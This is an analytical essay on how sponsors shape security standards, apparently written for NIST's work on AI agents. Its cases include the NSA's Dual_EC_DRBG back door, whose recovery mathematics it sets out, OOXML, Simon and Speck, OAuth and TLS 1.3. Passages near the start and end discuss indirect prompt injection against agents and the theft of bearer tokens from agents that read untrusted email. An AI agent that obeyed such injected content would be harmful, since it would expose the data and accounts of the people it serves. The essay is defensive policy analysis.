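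The criteria are a bigger problem. Agent security has no agreed score, and neither did AES, but cryptographers agreed on what counted as failure. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁷ operations on average, so an attack that needs far fewer reveals a flaw, whoever finds it and whatever their motive. Nobody has an equivalent for indirect prompt injection. A good result against a fixed set of malicious emails means little once attackers adapt, as Hayum and colleagues pointed out. The result also depends on the model, the tools the agent has and how long the attacker keeps trying.

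Some parts of an agent system have a clear test of failure. A rule that an agent may email only approved contacts has failed if a single message reaches anyone else. A permission to pay one bill has failed if somebody can use it to pay two. NIST could run a contest for components like these and test the model's resistance to attack separately, at regular intervals, with results that expire. This approach would leave out much of what worries people about agents, including harmful actions that stay within the rules.

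Entries in a contest also have to stay the same long enough for people to study them. NIST refused the repaired CRYPTON for this reason. Designers could agree to freeze a credential format for a year, but AI companies replace their models several times a year, and people may learn little about a new model from an attack on the previous one.

NIST could fairly easily copy the patent commitments it required for AES by making a royalty-free licence a condition of entry. Vendors make no such commitment when they comment in a docket. But a free licence removes less of a vendor's advantage here than it did with ciphers. Anyone can run AES without dealing with its designers, while somebody has to operate an agent directory or naming service, so GoDaddy could give away its design and still gain customers.

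Criticism without a competing design did not keep Dual_EC_DRBG, a suspect random number generator, out of a NIST standard. In the cipher contests, rivals looked for faults in each other's designs because a successful attack removed a competitor and made the attacker's reputation. They could publish these attacks freely because hardly anyone was using the candidate ciphers yet. Companies already use agents, so a published attack can hurt their customers. A competition over new designs would avoid some of this harm if it took place before anyone deployed them. The IETF got a similar benefit when researchers attacked drafts of TLS 1.3.

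Some of the strongest attackers now work for AI companies, which complicates their role as reviewers. Anthropic had no algorithm competing with HAWK or ML-KEM, but it developed MCP and would have a direct interest in any contest over agent protocols. Anthropic might criticize a rival protocol very well, but NIST would need people at other companies and universities, with models of similar strength, to examine MCP just as closely.

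Public attack also depends on the government allowing it. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses, separate from the lattice results, in some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but both companies withheld their methods after consulting the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the work down and wanted a "first look" at future findings. The proposed rules could also require security clearances (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on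 AI code-breaking work*).

Delaying publication of an attack may be reasonable when millions of people use the affected system, but it would do more harm in a contest over new designs. Biham, Knudsen and Rijmen could attack their rivals' ciphers without permission, and anyone could check their findings. If only cleared researchers could look for flaws and only officials saw the results, vendors and users would have to trust NIST's choice without seeing the evidence for it.

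## How has a single sponsor carried a weak or disputed standard through?

Sponsors have mostly carried weak or disputed standards through by knowing far more about the text than its reviewers did, and by working to a timetable that left reviewers little time to catch up. The NSA got a random number generator with a probable back door into ISO, NIST and ANSI standards between 2005 and 2007. Microsoft got its document format through ISO in 2008, seven months after losing the first vote. But when the NSA later proposed two new ciphers to ISO, Simon and Speck, the national bodies refused them, even though nobody had broken either one.

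Unlike Microsoft, which was a vendor with a product to protect, the NSA is a government agency. Vendors helped spread its generator mainly by building it into their products.

### The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. A computer usually gathers a little real randomness from its hardware, then uses an algorithm called a generator to stretch it into as many numbers as it needs. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can compute every number that follows, so the output must not reveal the state.

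Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP. This is quick to compute, but nobody has a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out what the generator does at each step. If its state is the number s₁, and x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, then:

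- the output is r₁ = x(s₁Q), without its first 16 bits;
- the next state is s₂ = x(s₁P).

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. This person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and uses the curve's equation to recover the point R = s₁Q. Multiplying R by d gives

dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

and the horizontal coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. From there the attacker can calculate every later output, including the secret keys. Some such d exists for any P and Q, but finding it from the points alone means solving the problem that nobody can solve. Outsiders therefore had no way to tell whether the people who chose the points had kept d.

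The attack works on real connections because a web server setting up an encrypted session sends some of its random numbers openly and turns others into keys. The original d has never become public, so Bernstein and other researchers tested the attack by replacing the points in four software libraries with their own. With 16 processors, they needed under three seconds to break a connection that used one version of BSAFE, a library from the vendor RSA Security. Another version took about an hour.

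### Warnings during the review

The NSA supplied the Dual EC generator, but few readers of the drafts could have known that. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust described it at a NIST workshop in July 2004, and NIST's eventual standard, SP 800-90, listed two NIST employees as its authors. One of them, John Kelsey, concedes in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that NIST had named its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements.

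In October 2004 Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Anyone who has that private key can work out d. The NSA could have generated Q by an open procedure that left nobody knowing d, but Johnson wrote that the agency had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

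By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the ANSI committee in 2005 about the possible back door. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a company that sold elliptic curve cryptography, had found it by January of that year. They applied for a patent that covered it and apparently did not tell the committee.

The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices that used them needed to pass federal testing. NIST compromised by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points. But NIST advised users not to do so, and a product could pass the federal tests only with the NSA's points. Kelsey writes that nobody seems to have ever used the alternative.

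Researchers also found a more ordinary defect, a bias in the generator's output. Kristian Gjøsteen, in Norway, demonstrated it in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack in May. The obvious repair was to discard more of each output. Discarding more would also have closed the back door, because an attacker can guess 16 missing bits but not 100. The NSA told NIST that no repair was needed, and NIST accepted this.

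Both papers arrived after the deadline. NIST had published its draft on 16 December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February, giving reviewers six and a half weeks, including the winter holidays. It still acted on comments that an engineer at Pitney Bowes sent two days late and on others that Johnson sent at the end of March. In June 2006 it published the standard with the generator included and its bias uncorrected.

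A March 2007 revision made the back door more reliable. Under the 2006 version, a program could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request, which often stopped the back door from working. The revision added one more update of the state at the end of each request, which made the back door work again. The official reason was to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that, which would not have restored the back door.

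Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, described the possible back door at a large cryptography conference that August. In November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard.

### ISO's adoption and the RSA contract

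ISO adopted Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST did. By the summer of 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved a draft ISO standard on random numbers that did not include the generator. Only the United States objected to the "whole document". It proposed that ISO work instead from 153 pages it had attached, which were based on an unfinished ANSI standard and included the generator and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard that included the generator in 2005. NSA documents describe how the agency guided the proposal through four ISO meetings, according to *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017).

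The generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so being included in three standards would probably not have made it popular. But RSA Security made it the default in BSAFE, which other companies built into their own products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator into its products.

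Richard George, a former NSA technical director, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. If Reuters was right about the contract, his account is hard to believe, because the NSA would have been paying for others to use it.

Dual_EC_DRBG lost its official support only after newspapers reported in September 2013 on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, including by influencing standards. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. NIST later removed it from the draft of a revised standard (NIST, 2014) and left it out of the final revision in June 2015. ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

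### What the 2014 review found

NIST asked its standing advisory committee to examine what had gone wrong, and the committee recruited seven outside experts. Each wrote a report, and NIST published all seven with the committee's own report in July 2014.

They found that NIST had nobody on its staff with expertise in elliptic curves when it assessed the generator. At the time, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" in a draft passage on the generator's security and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. In another note, he asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could look over the text, so he was relying partly on the sponsor to check its own submission.

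Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA". NIST's staff largely agreed. They told the panel that they had asked whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The second question is better for any submission because answering it doesn't require judging the submitter's honesty.

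NIST also kept poor records. Steven Lipner of Microsoft found that it had handled the warnings informally and kept no clear account of how it resolved them, so it struggled to explain its decisions years later. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at Leuven, called NIST negligent but could not tell from the available documents whether it had been complicit. The panel members disagreed about the NSA's role. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the agency had created a back door, while Lipner saw no clear sign that NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm.

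Kelsey adds a cause largely unrelated to secrecy: the generator had a champion on the ANSI editing committee, whose members minimised outside criticism and wanted existing products to comply with the standard. Felten similarly says that committees will often accept a proposal from one strong-willed member if it "seems harmless".

Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer who also served on the panel, thought the direct harm might be small, since few people may have used the generator. But he called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable", according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. The NSA later lost support at ISO because of that damage.

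### Office Open XML

Microsoft's sponsorship of Office Open XML (OOXML), the format of Word's .docx files and the matching spreadsheet and slide files, involved no hidden weakness. In the mid-2000s some governments, including Massachusetts, wanted to keep their documents in open formats, and in 2006 ISO approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun backed. Microsoft could have lost government customers if its own format had no comparable status.

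In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry standards body, approved OOXML and sent it to ISO on a fast track, a procedure that lets a recognised outside body put a finished standard to a ballot without the usual working drafts. The text was about 6,000 pages long, while OpenDocument's was roughly 700. National bodies had a month to point out conflicts with existing standards and then five months before the vote, so a reviewer would have had to read about 40 pages a day to finish it in those five months.

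Much of the draft's length came from the need to represent whatever people had saved in older versions of Office. A few settings required software to imitate those versions, for example by spacing text as Word 95 did. The draft didn't describe that spacing, and only Microsoft could supply the information.

OOXML failed both of ISO's tests in the ballot that closed on 2 September 2007. Among the countries active in the committee, 53% of votes were in favour, short of the required two-thirds. Of all votes cast, 26% were against, above the 25% limit. The national bodies also submitted 3,522 comments. Many were duplicates, so Ecma reduced them to 1,027 and drafted a response to each.

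Delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to settle these responses. Seven-hour days would have allowed about two minutes for each response. The delegates discussed roughly a fifth of them and dealt with the rest by written ballot, in which a delegation could vote on individual responses or take one position on all that remained. Many delegations abstained on most of them. The national bodies then had 30 days to decide, without a complete revised text, whether to change their September votes.

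The standard passed in the final count, with 75% of the votes from active countries in favour and 14% of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, partly over how the Geneva meeting was handled. The management boards of ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals in August, and ISO published the standard that November.

Many people also objected to how some countries had reached their positions. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted in favour in August 2007. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft acknowledged the message and called it a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. About ten countries also became active members of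 the ISO committee in the weeks before the September ballot, and most of them voted for OOXML. Norway's national body voted yes in 2008 although most members of its technical committee were opposed.

Microsoft's opponents lobbied too. IBM, which sold products based on OpenDocument, campaigned against OOXML in many countries, so some of the "no" votes also reflected a commercial interest. The rules generally allowed any company that paid the fee to join a national committee. But a company that joined on the day of the vote could hardly have helped review the 6,000-page specification.

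Microsoft had a reasonable defence of the result. The review led to thousands of corrections, including descriptions of some old behaviour the draft had left unexplained. Control of future versions passed to an ISO committee, and Microsoft promised not to enforce the patents other implementers would need. Programmers had previously worked out much of the older .doc format by trial and error. Today Google Docs, LibreOffice and Apple's Pages can open and save .docx files.

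But publishing good documentation would have brought much of this benefit without ISO's approval, which Microsoft needed mainly for government sales. Microsoft was also slow to implement the committee's changes. Delegates had separated a cleaner "strict" version of the format from a "transitional" one that kept the old features. In 2010 Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, complained publicly that Office still saved files only in the transitional version. Office 2013 was the first release that could save in the strict version.

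### Why ISO refused Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two lightweight ciphers designed for devices with very little computing power, such as the radio tags that shops attach to goods. The United States proposed them to ISO in 2014, though ANSI told Reuters it had only forwarded the NSA's proposal and did not endorse it.

The NSA started with some of the same advantages as before. Two of the ciphers' designers became editors of the ISO text, which let them draft the questions sent to other countries. In the first call for views, the editors asked whether ISO should include the ciphers at all. Russia and the United States said yes, while Germany and Norway said no. The editors left the question out of the next call and later told objectors that the committee had already decided it.

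This time the delegates knew about Dual_EC_DRBG. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Menn "I don't trust the designers", and all seven German experts were "very concerned". Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but admitted that trust in US government participants was "non-existent".

The opponents mainly asked for a design rationale, which usually explains what attacks a cipher's designers have tried and why they chose its settings. In 2017 the NSA produced a 22-page paper that put the safety margin, the share of a cipher's rounds that no known attack reaches, at 25% or more for every version. Some delegates recalculated it from other figures in the paper and got no more than 18% for any version of Speck, and as little as 12.5% for one version of Simon. The NSA replied that the delegates had treated a deliberately cautious estimate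 as exact, and it halved that estimate in a revised paper. According to the opponents, the agency's editors also refused to say whether they knew of attacks that academics had not published.

National bodies voted on the ciphers three times. The table compares these votes with the two on OOXML, counting only active countries for OOXML and leaving out abstentions.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
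|---|---|---|---|
| OOXML, September 2007 | 17 | 15 | 53% |
| OOXML, March 2008 | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Simon and Speck, February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Simon and Speck, August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Simon and Speck, February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Between ballots, the NSA dropped every version with a block smaller than 128 bits. This raised support to just above two-thirds in August 2017, but ISO also expects a committee to resolve sustained objections, and the working group called another ballot. When support fell again, delegates from 16 countries met in Wuhan in April 2018. Eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

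NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* points out that a majority backed the ciphers at every ballot and that more than 70 published analyses support their security. It also states that the NSA knows of no technique for exploiting them. That statement comes close to answering the question that the editors had refused to answer, but the project was over by then. The working group said that the cancellation did not reflect the ciphers' quality.

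ISO may therefore have rejected two sound ciphers. The rejection probably did little harm, since similar ciphers already existed and NIST later chose another lightweight design, Ascon, through an open competition. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Menn that there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed Simon and Speck.

The refusal also applied to only one committee. Another ISO committee, which handles barcodes and radio tags, was working on its own standards for the two ciphers, and ISO (2018) published the Simon standard in October, six months after the Wuhan meeting. In its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, the NSA welcomed the pair as protection for tags used in supply chains. Both standards are still in force. The second edition of the Speck standard (ISO, 2026) includes 64-bit and 96-bit blocks, which the NSA had given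 up in the security committee.

The technical case for treating tags differently is that a cipher with a 64-bit block starts to leak patterns only after encrypting roughly 34 gigabytes under one key, and a tag on a crate will never send that much. But a sponsor that loses in one committee can still win in another, where fewer members may be cryptographers.

### How one sponsor prevails

A long text favours the sponsor because its staff already know it when everyone else starts reading. Wagner described how companies can overwhelm an agency with technical material, and the length of OOXML overwhelmed national committees in much the same way. The United States' 2003 submission to ISO was far shorter, at 153 pages, but one suspect algorithm among several was still easy to miss. Dozens of researchers studied Simon and Speck, which were short enough for a graduate student to study.

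Deadlines have a similar effect. A sponsor can take years to prepare a text, while its critics get only the comment period, and finding a serious flaw may take longer. Gjøsteen needed only a few weeks more than the comment period allowed. The opponents of Simon and Speck had more than three years, partly because they kept voting to delay.

Expertise probably mattered most. In 2005 the NSA could say that it had chosen its points by a classified method, and NIST had nobody who could press the matter. In 2017 the delegates included people who design and break ciphers for a living, and they noticed that the paper's figures didn't add up. Microsoft's advantage was harder to remove, because training alone would not have told an outsider how Word 95 spaced its text.

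Recruited votes are mostly a danger at ISO, where a country with no expertise has the same vote as one with seven cryptographers. The NSA did not need to recruit votes for Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST does not put its standards to a vote and the ANSI committee was small. In the first ballot on Simon and Speck, 26 countries abstained, which left the decision to those with a firm view. If a few of the abstaining countries had been persuaded to vote yes, as happened with OOXML, the ciphers would have passed.

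Existing products also helped both successful sponsors. Some devices already used the NSA's generator, and Microsoft's customers had years of stored documents. Simon and Speck had few existing users, and delegates counted that against them.

Expertise is the most relevant of these for NIST's work on AI agents. NIST can extend a deadline or ask for a shorter text, but much of the evidence about how agents fail in use is in vendors' logs. If a vendor proposes a control and cites its own logs as the reason, NIST's staff could be in much the same position as Kelsey when he asked where Q came from.

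## What happens when vendors write the drafts themselves?

Vendors' engineers write most of what the IETF publishes. The IETF's record suggests that their employers' interests slow the work and can leave a standard with too many options. But companies with products in use also find faults that outside reviewers would have missed.

*HTTP Cookies* (2001), a history of the standard behind browser cookies, notes that by custom these engineers still speak for themselves and not for their employers.

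### How commercial interest slows agreement

The best evidence on how much employers' interests matter comes from *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe. It covers the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in the years when the internet turned from a research network into a business. People from companies made up about half of IETF participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Standards took longer to agree over the same period, and Simcoe investigated whether the growing share of company participants had caused the slowdown.

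The June 2010 version of the study covers 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. For each group, Simcoe measured what share of the organisations on its mailing list had .com or .net addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing more and less commercial groups would be misleading, because companies may flock to the hardest problems. But working groups also publish informational and experimental documents. These go through the same review, but nobody has to follow them, so rivals have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe used them as a control group. In simplified form, the model is:

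days to agreement = αS + βC + τ(S × C) + other factors

S is 1 for a proposed standard and 0 for other documents, and C is the commercial share of the mailing list in percent. The coefficient β measures any delay that each percentage point of C adds to all documents, and τ measures the extra delay it adds only to proposed standards.

Simcoe's main estimate of τ is 7.8 more days of discussion for each percentage point of commercial share. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight more months of discussion for a typical standard. Other estimation methods give effects of different sizes.

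| Method | Extra days per point | Extra days for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 234 |
| Using only closely comparable documents | 6.8 | 204 |
| Comparing documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Allowing for drafts that changed type during review | 12.3 | 369 |
| Looking at standards alone, without the control group | 4.2 | 126 |

The delay appears under all five methods, so the effect is probably real, but it could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the main estimate. The ratio is also a crude measure of conflict, since you can't tell from a .com address what its owner's employer wanted.

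Simcoe explains the delay with a bargaining model in which each company backs its own design and the losers may have to rework their products. Some delay helps everyone, because the designs improve while people argue. Delay becomes wasteful when losing is expensive and the winner can't easily compensate the loser. Standards bodies discourage cash payments, so the winner usually offers a technical compromise or an easy patent licence. Drafts from universities and non-profits took three to six months longer still, perhaps because their authors had less to trade, whereas a large vendor can give way in one group and ask for support in another.

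The effect was strongest for protocols close to users' software, where companies were launching new products. Protocols for AI agents are also close to users' software, so similar disputes seem likely. The compromises that end such disputes can also make the design worse, which may cancel out the benefit of the extra time.

### Who writes the drafts now

The IETF has slowed further since then. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the median document took 469 days from first draft to publication in 2001 and 1,170 days in 2020. Commercial interest can explain only a small part of that increase. Companies already supplied over 80% of participants in 2001, so by Simcoe's main estimate even a rise to 100% would add only about 156 days, compared with the actual increase of 701. The documents didn't get longer, but their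 authors corresponded with many more people.

Authorship also became more concentrated. The ten leading affiliations accounted for 35.4% of authors in 2020, up from 25.6% in 2001. Cisco, which makes network equipment, employed about 12% of authors in 2020, Huawei 7.1% and Google 3.8%. Microsoft's share had fallen to 0.7%. The share of authors from universities rose from 8.1% to 13.6%.

*Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025), a newer study that followed 73,764 people from 2001 to 2023, found less of a trend. The variety of organisations involved grew at first, then levelled off or fell, and fewer organisations were writing drafts by the end. But in their slides, the researchers describe the concentration of participation as only "(very) roughly stable". They knew the employers of just 41% of these people, so neither study is conclusive.

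The IETF charges no membership fee, which may help keep it more open than some other bodies. Organisations pay to join the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) measured how unevenly representatives were spread across organisations, using the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation has the same number and close to 1 if one has nearly all of them. The index was 0.68 in the W3C's chartered groups and 0.44 in its other groups, and Google had by far the most representatives. The study suggests that the fee favours large companies, but it did not test this.

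Companies with many authors at the IETF also tend to get their drafts adopted. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) identified the 915 best-connected authors of 2015–2019, 342 of whom came from ten organisations. Working groups had adopted about 17% of the 11,632 drafts in the study. Drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper were more likely to be adopted, and those with an author from China Mobile were less likely. Groups may favour familiar companies, but Cisco may also employ people who know what a group will accept. The standing of a draft's best-connected author on the mailing lists predicted adoption slightly better than any single employer did.

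Rival companies also write drafts together far more often than they used to. Joint drafts by authors from different organisations rose from 772 in 2000–2004 to 3,083 in 2015–2019. The practice continues in work on agents, where staff of China Telecom, Huawei and New H3C wrote *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration Infrastructure Architecture* together (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A joint draft has at least been through some argument between competitors, although all three of these companies sell networks or network equipment.

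Author counts don't measure the advantage a vendor gains by deploying a design before proposing it as a standard. Google used two protocols, SPDY and QUIC, in its own products before it brought them to the IETF, where SPDY became HTTP/2. In *Collaboration in the IETF*, Welzl, Oepen and colleagues call this "shoot first, discuss later" and ask whether large companies that work this way are still really collaborating. Work on QUIC was largely collaborative, since the IETF group spent five years on it and replaced Google's own encryption with TLS 1.3.

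### OAuth 2.0 and the cost of compromise

A small community of web developers created the first version of OAuth so that, for example, a printing site could fetch someone's photos. In 2009, engineers from Microsoft, Google and Yahoo proposed a simpler protocol called WRAP, and the IETF combined the two into OAuth 2.0. Eran Hammer, who had led the work on the original, became the main editor of OAuth 2.0.

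The biggest change was in how a program proves it has permission. Under OAuth 1.0, the printing site signed each request with a secret that it never sent. Under OAuth 2.0, it normally attaches a "bearer token", and the photo service hands over the photos to anyone who presents that token, much as a shop accepts a banknote from anyone. Many developers had found the signatures hard to get right, and TLS already encrypts the token in transit. But TLS doesn't protect a token that ends up in a log file or that the site sends to the wrong server.

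Hammer resigned in June 2012 and explained why in a blog post the following month. He wrote that OAuth 2.0 was "more complex, less interoperable, less useful, more incomplete, and most importantly, less secure" than its predecessor (*OAuth 2.0*, 2012). His main security complaint was that the new version had dropped its own cryptography and relied "solely on TLS", according to excerpts that Melvin Carvalho (2012) forwarded to a W3C mailing list. Hammer blamed a conflict between two cultures, web developers and people who worked on systems for large organisations. Most of the web developers had gradually left, and those who remained wanted the protocol to cover their special cases.

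Where participants couldn't agree, the group often made a feature optional or left it undefined. It also started calling OAuth a "framework" instead of a protocol, and acknowledged in the final text that the specification is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". Options are an easy concession in Simcoe's sense, because no company has to give up its design. Developers then have to work out which combinations are safe.

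Hannes Tschofenig (2012), one of the group's chairs and an employee of Nokia Siemens Networks, replied in *Re: Oauth blog post* that the group had simply disagreed with its editor about the design, particularly about one security decision. "Nothing uncommon so far", he added. Another participant in the thread offered a practical defence, suggesting that Google was already using OAuth 2.0 widely and that web developers could rely on ready-made libraries without reading the specification.

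That answer suits Google better than a start-up. Google can write libraries for its own services, and enough developers want to use those services that they will learn whatever version it chooses. A small company needs other people's software to work with its server without changes. One developer who had just spent weeks building a library from the latest draft agreed with Hammer that the text was a mess and wanted signatures back (*OAuth 2.0 and the road to Hell*, 2012).

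Dick Hardt, who had co-written WRAP, took over as editor, and the IETF published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012. Hammer had predicted that it would spread widely for lack of alternatives, suffer major security failures within a couple of years, and become "another hated protocol you are stuck with" (Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec*, 2012). He was right that it would spread but less accurate about when the failures would come. Stolen bearer tokens have still done real damage. In August 2025, attackers took OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chat product, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

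The IETF has since closed some of the options. Torsten Lodderstedt, who edited an early analysis of threats to OAuth, observed that the protocol left deployments "a certain degree of freedom". In January 2025 he and three co-authors published security guidance that took some of that freedom away:

- a program must no longer ask for the user's password and exchange it for a token;
- a service should not return tokens through the browser's address bar, where they can leak;
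- a service must send the user back only to an address that exactly matches one registered in advance, with a narrow exception for programs on the user's own device;
- tokens should be tied to a key that the rightful program holds.

Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the last of these, restores much of what Hammer wanted by having the program sign a small proof for each request. The IETF standardised it in 2023, eleven years after Hammer left, and NIST recommended it for agents in August 2026. His design may still not have been better overall, because OAuth might not have spread as far if every developer had needed to get signatures right from the start.

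Agents mostly use the repaired version of OAuth. MCP relies on OAuth 2.1, which leaves out the password method and the one that puts tokens in the address bar. But MCP programs still normally send bearer tokens. Hammer's old objection to these tokens matters more for agents than it did for a photo-printing site, because an agent may hold tokens for a dozen services while it reads emails from strangers.

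### What browser makers measured for TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, had unusually thorough reviewers. Academic researchers checked drafts with software for analysing protocols, and in 2016 they found a flaw that let an attacker impersonate a user. The group then fixed it. But browser makers ran into a problem that analysing the text could not have revealed.

When a browser opens a connection, it indicates which versions of TLS it supports, and an older server is supposed to choose the newest one it also supports. Many servers instead dropped the connection when they received a version number they didn't support. The working group therefore left the old version field at 1.2 and put the real number in a new field, which old servers ignore.

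Equipment between the browser and the server also caused trouble. Companies and schools use such devices to filter or inspect traffic, and some were designed on the assumption that every connection would look like TLS 1.2. After Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, Chromebooks in a Maryland school district could no longer connect through the district's filtering equipment. Google switched the feature off again.

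Over the following months, Google, Mozilla and others tested variants on real users' connections and counted how many failed. The variant that worked best makes a TLS 1.3 connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session. The browser and server exchange a session number that has no function and a message that both ignore. The group added it in late 2017. This workaround is ugly and delayed the standard, but it doesn't weaken the encryption. Without it, many people would have blamed TLS 1.3 for breaking their internet access.

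Only a company with a widely used browser could have produced this evidence, since nobody has a list of every filtering device in every school. For the same reason, outsiders had difficulty checking it. It helped that rival browser makers saw similar failures and that the fix favoured none of them. Agent developers, by contrast, have so far mostly reported on their own products. The TLS group could learn from the measurements which designs would connect, but even with more data it would still have had to judge which security properties were worth keeping.

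### The banks' request and the ETSI variant

The group had to make that decision when banks asked it to keep a feature it had removed. In older versions of TLS, a browser could choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's long-lived RSA key and send it. A bank could copy that key to a monitoring device, which could then decrypt recorded traffic to look for malware, trace faults or supervise employees' messages. Anyone who stole the key could also decrypt recorded traffic, even from years before.

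In the usual TLS 1.3 exchange, the browser picks a random number a and the server picks b. They send each other gᵃ and gᵇ, and each combines its own number with what it received to get the same secret, gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ. The browser and server then delete a and b, so a key stolen later can't decrypt old recordings, a property called forward secrecy. The group considered it important enough to remove the RSA method from the draft in mid-2014, as Rapid7 (2016) explains.

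On 22 September 2016, Andrew Kennedy wrote to the group on behalf of BITS, the technology arm of an association of large US financial companies. He asked it to keep the RSA method and postpone the final call for comments until someone found a workable alternative. He argued that decrypting traffic at extra points along the way would add delay and risk. By then the group was on its fifteenth draft. Watson Ladd, a participant, invited BITS to propose a solution but added, "don't pretend your problems are our problems".

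BITS replied that the feature could be optional. In the same 2016 discussion, a participant mentioned another approach, in which the server uses the same b for every connection. A monitoring device that knows b can take gᵃ from a recording and compute the secret, (gᵃ)ᵇ. This gives the bank the access it wants but removes forward secrecy for as long as anyone keeps b.

Supporters brought versions of this idea to the IETF in 2017 and 2018. The second version, from former IETF chair Russ Housley, let the browser refuse to be monitored. Critics worried that an employer or a government could block anyone who refused. CyberScoop reported before the March 2018 meeting that the financial industry was "so far failing" to win support, and the meeting ended without consensus. According to IP-Watch (2018), Housley then noted that the industry could go to another body, such as the European Telecommunications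 Standards Institute (ETSI).

BITS had taken the idea to ETSI in 2017, according to PortSwigger's *No going back on forward secrecy*, so it was already preparing an alternative before the last refusal. ETSI published the result, called eTLS, in October 2018. eTLS changes the TLS 1.3 key exchange by having the server reuse its key and requiring the server's certificate to carry a notice that eTLS is in use. ETSI says neither change affects an ordinary TLS 1.3 browser (*ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*). A browser could therefore connect to an eTLS server without its user noticing, unless somebody had programmed the browser to look for the notice.

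The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the eTLS variant "snake oil" and warned that it could make data breaches much worse. That criticism is fair for a public website, but a bank that uses eTLS only between its own machines mostly risks its own data and its customers' records. The IETF objected to the name because it made eTLS sound like an official version of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security.

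Because the IETF refused, TLS 1.3 has no such mode, and organisations that want one have to choose a separate specification without the TLS name. But the proposal's supporters gained a recognised standard they could take to a third body. PortSwigger reports that ETSI asked NIST to delay its new guidelines on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead. NIST published the guidelines in August 2019 and told federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by January 2024.

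Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole predicted this kind of move in a 2006 paper that Simcoe discusses. In their model, a company takes its technology to the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. Simcoe thought this would matter little at the IETF because it had very few competitors in internet standards. The banks still found another body, as the NSA did when it got Simon and Speck through a second ISO committee. One list that Simcoe cites had more than 400 standards bodies and consortia in 2009, so sponsors have many places to try. But a friendlier body's approval is usually worth less, and the sponsor may still have to persuade people who know that the first body refused.

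## Who is writing the agent protocols now, and who can refuse them?

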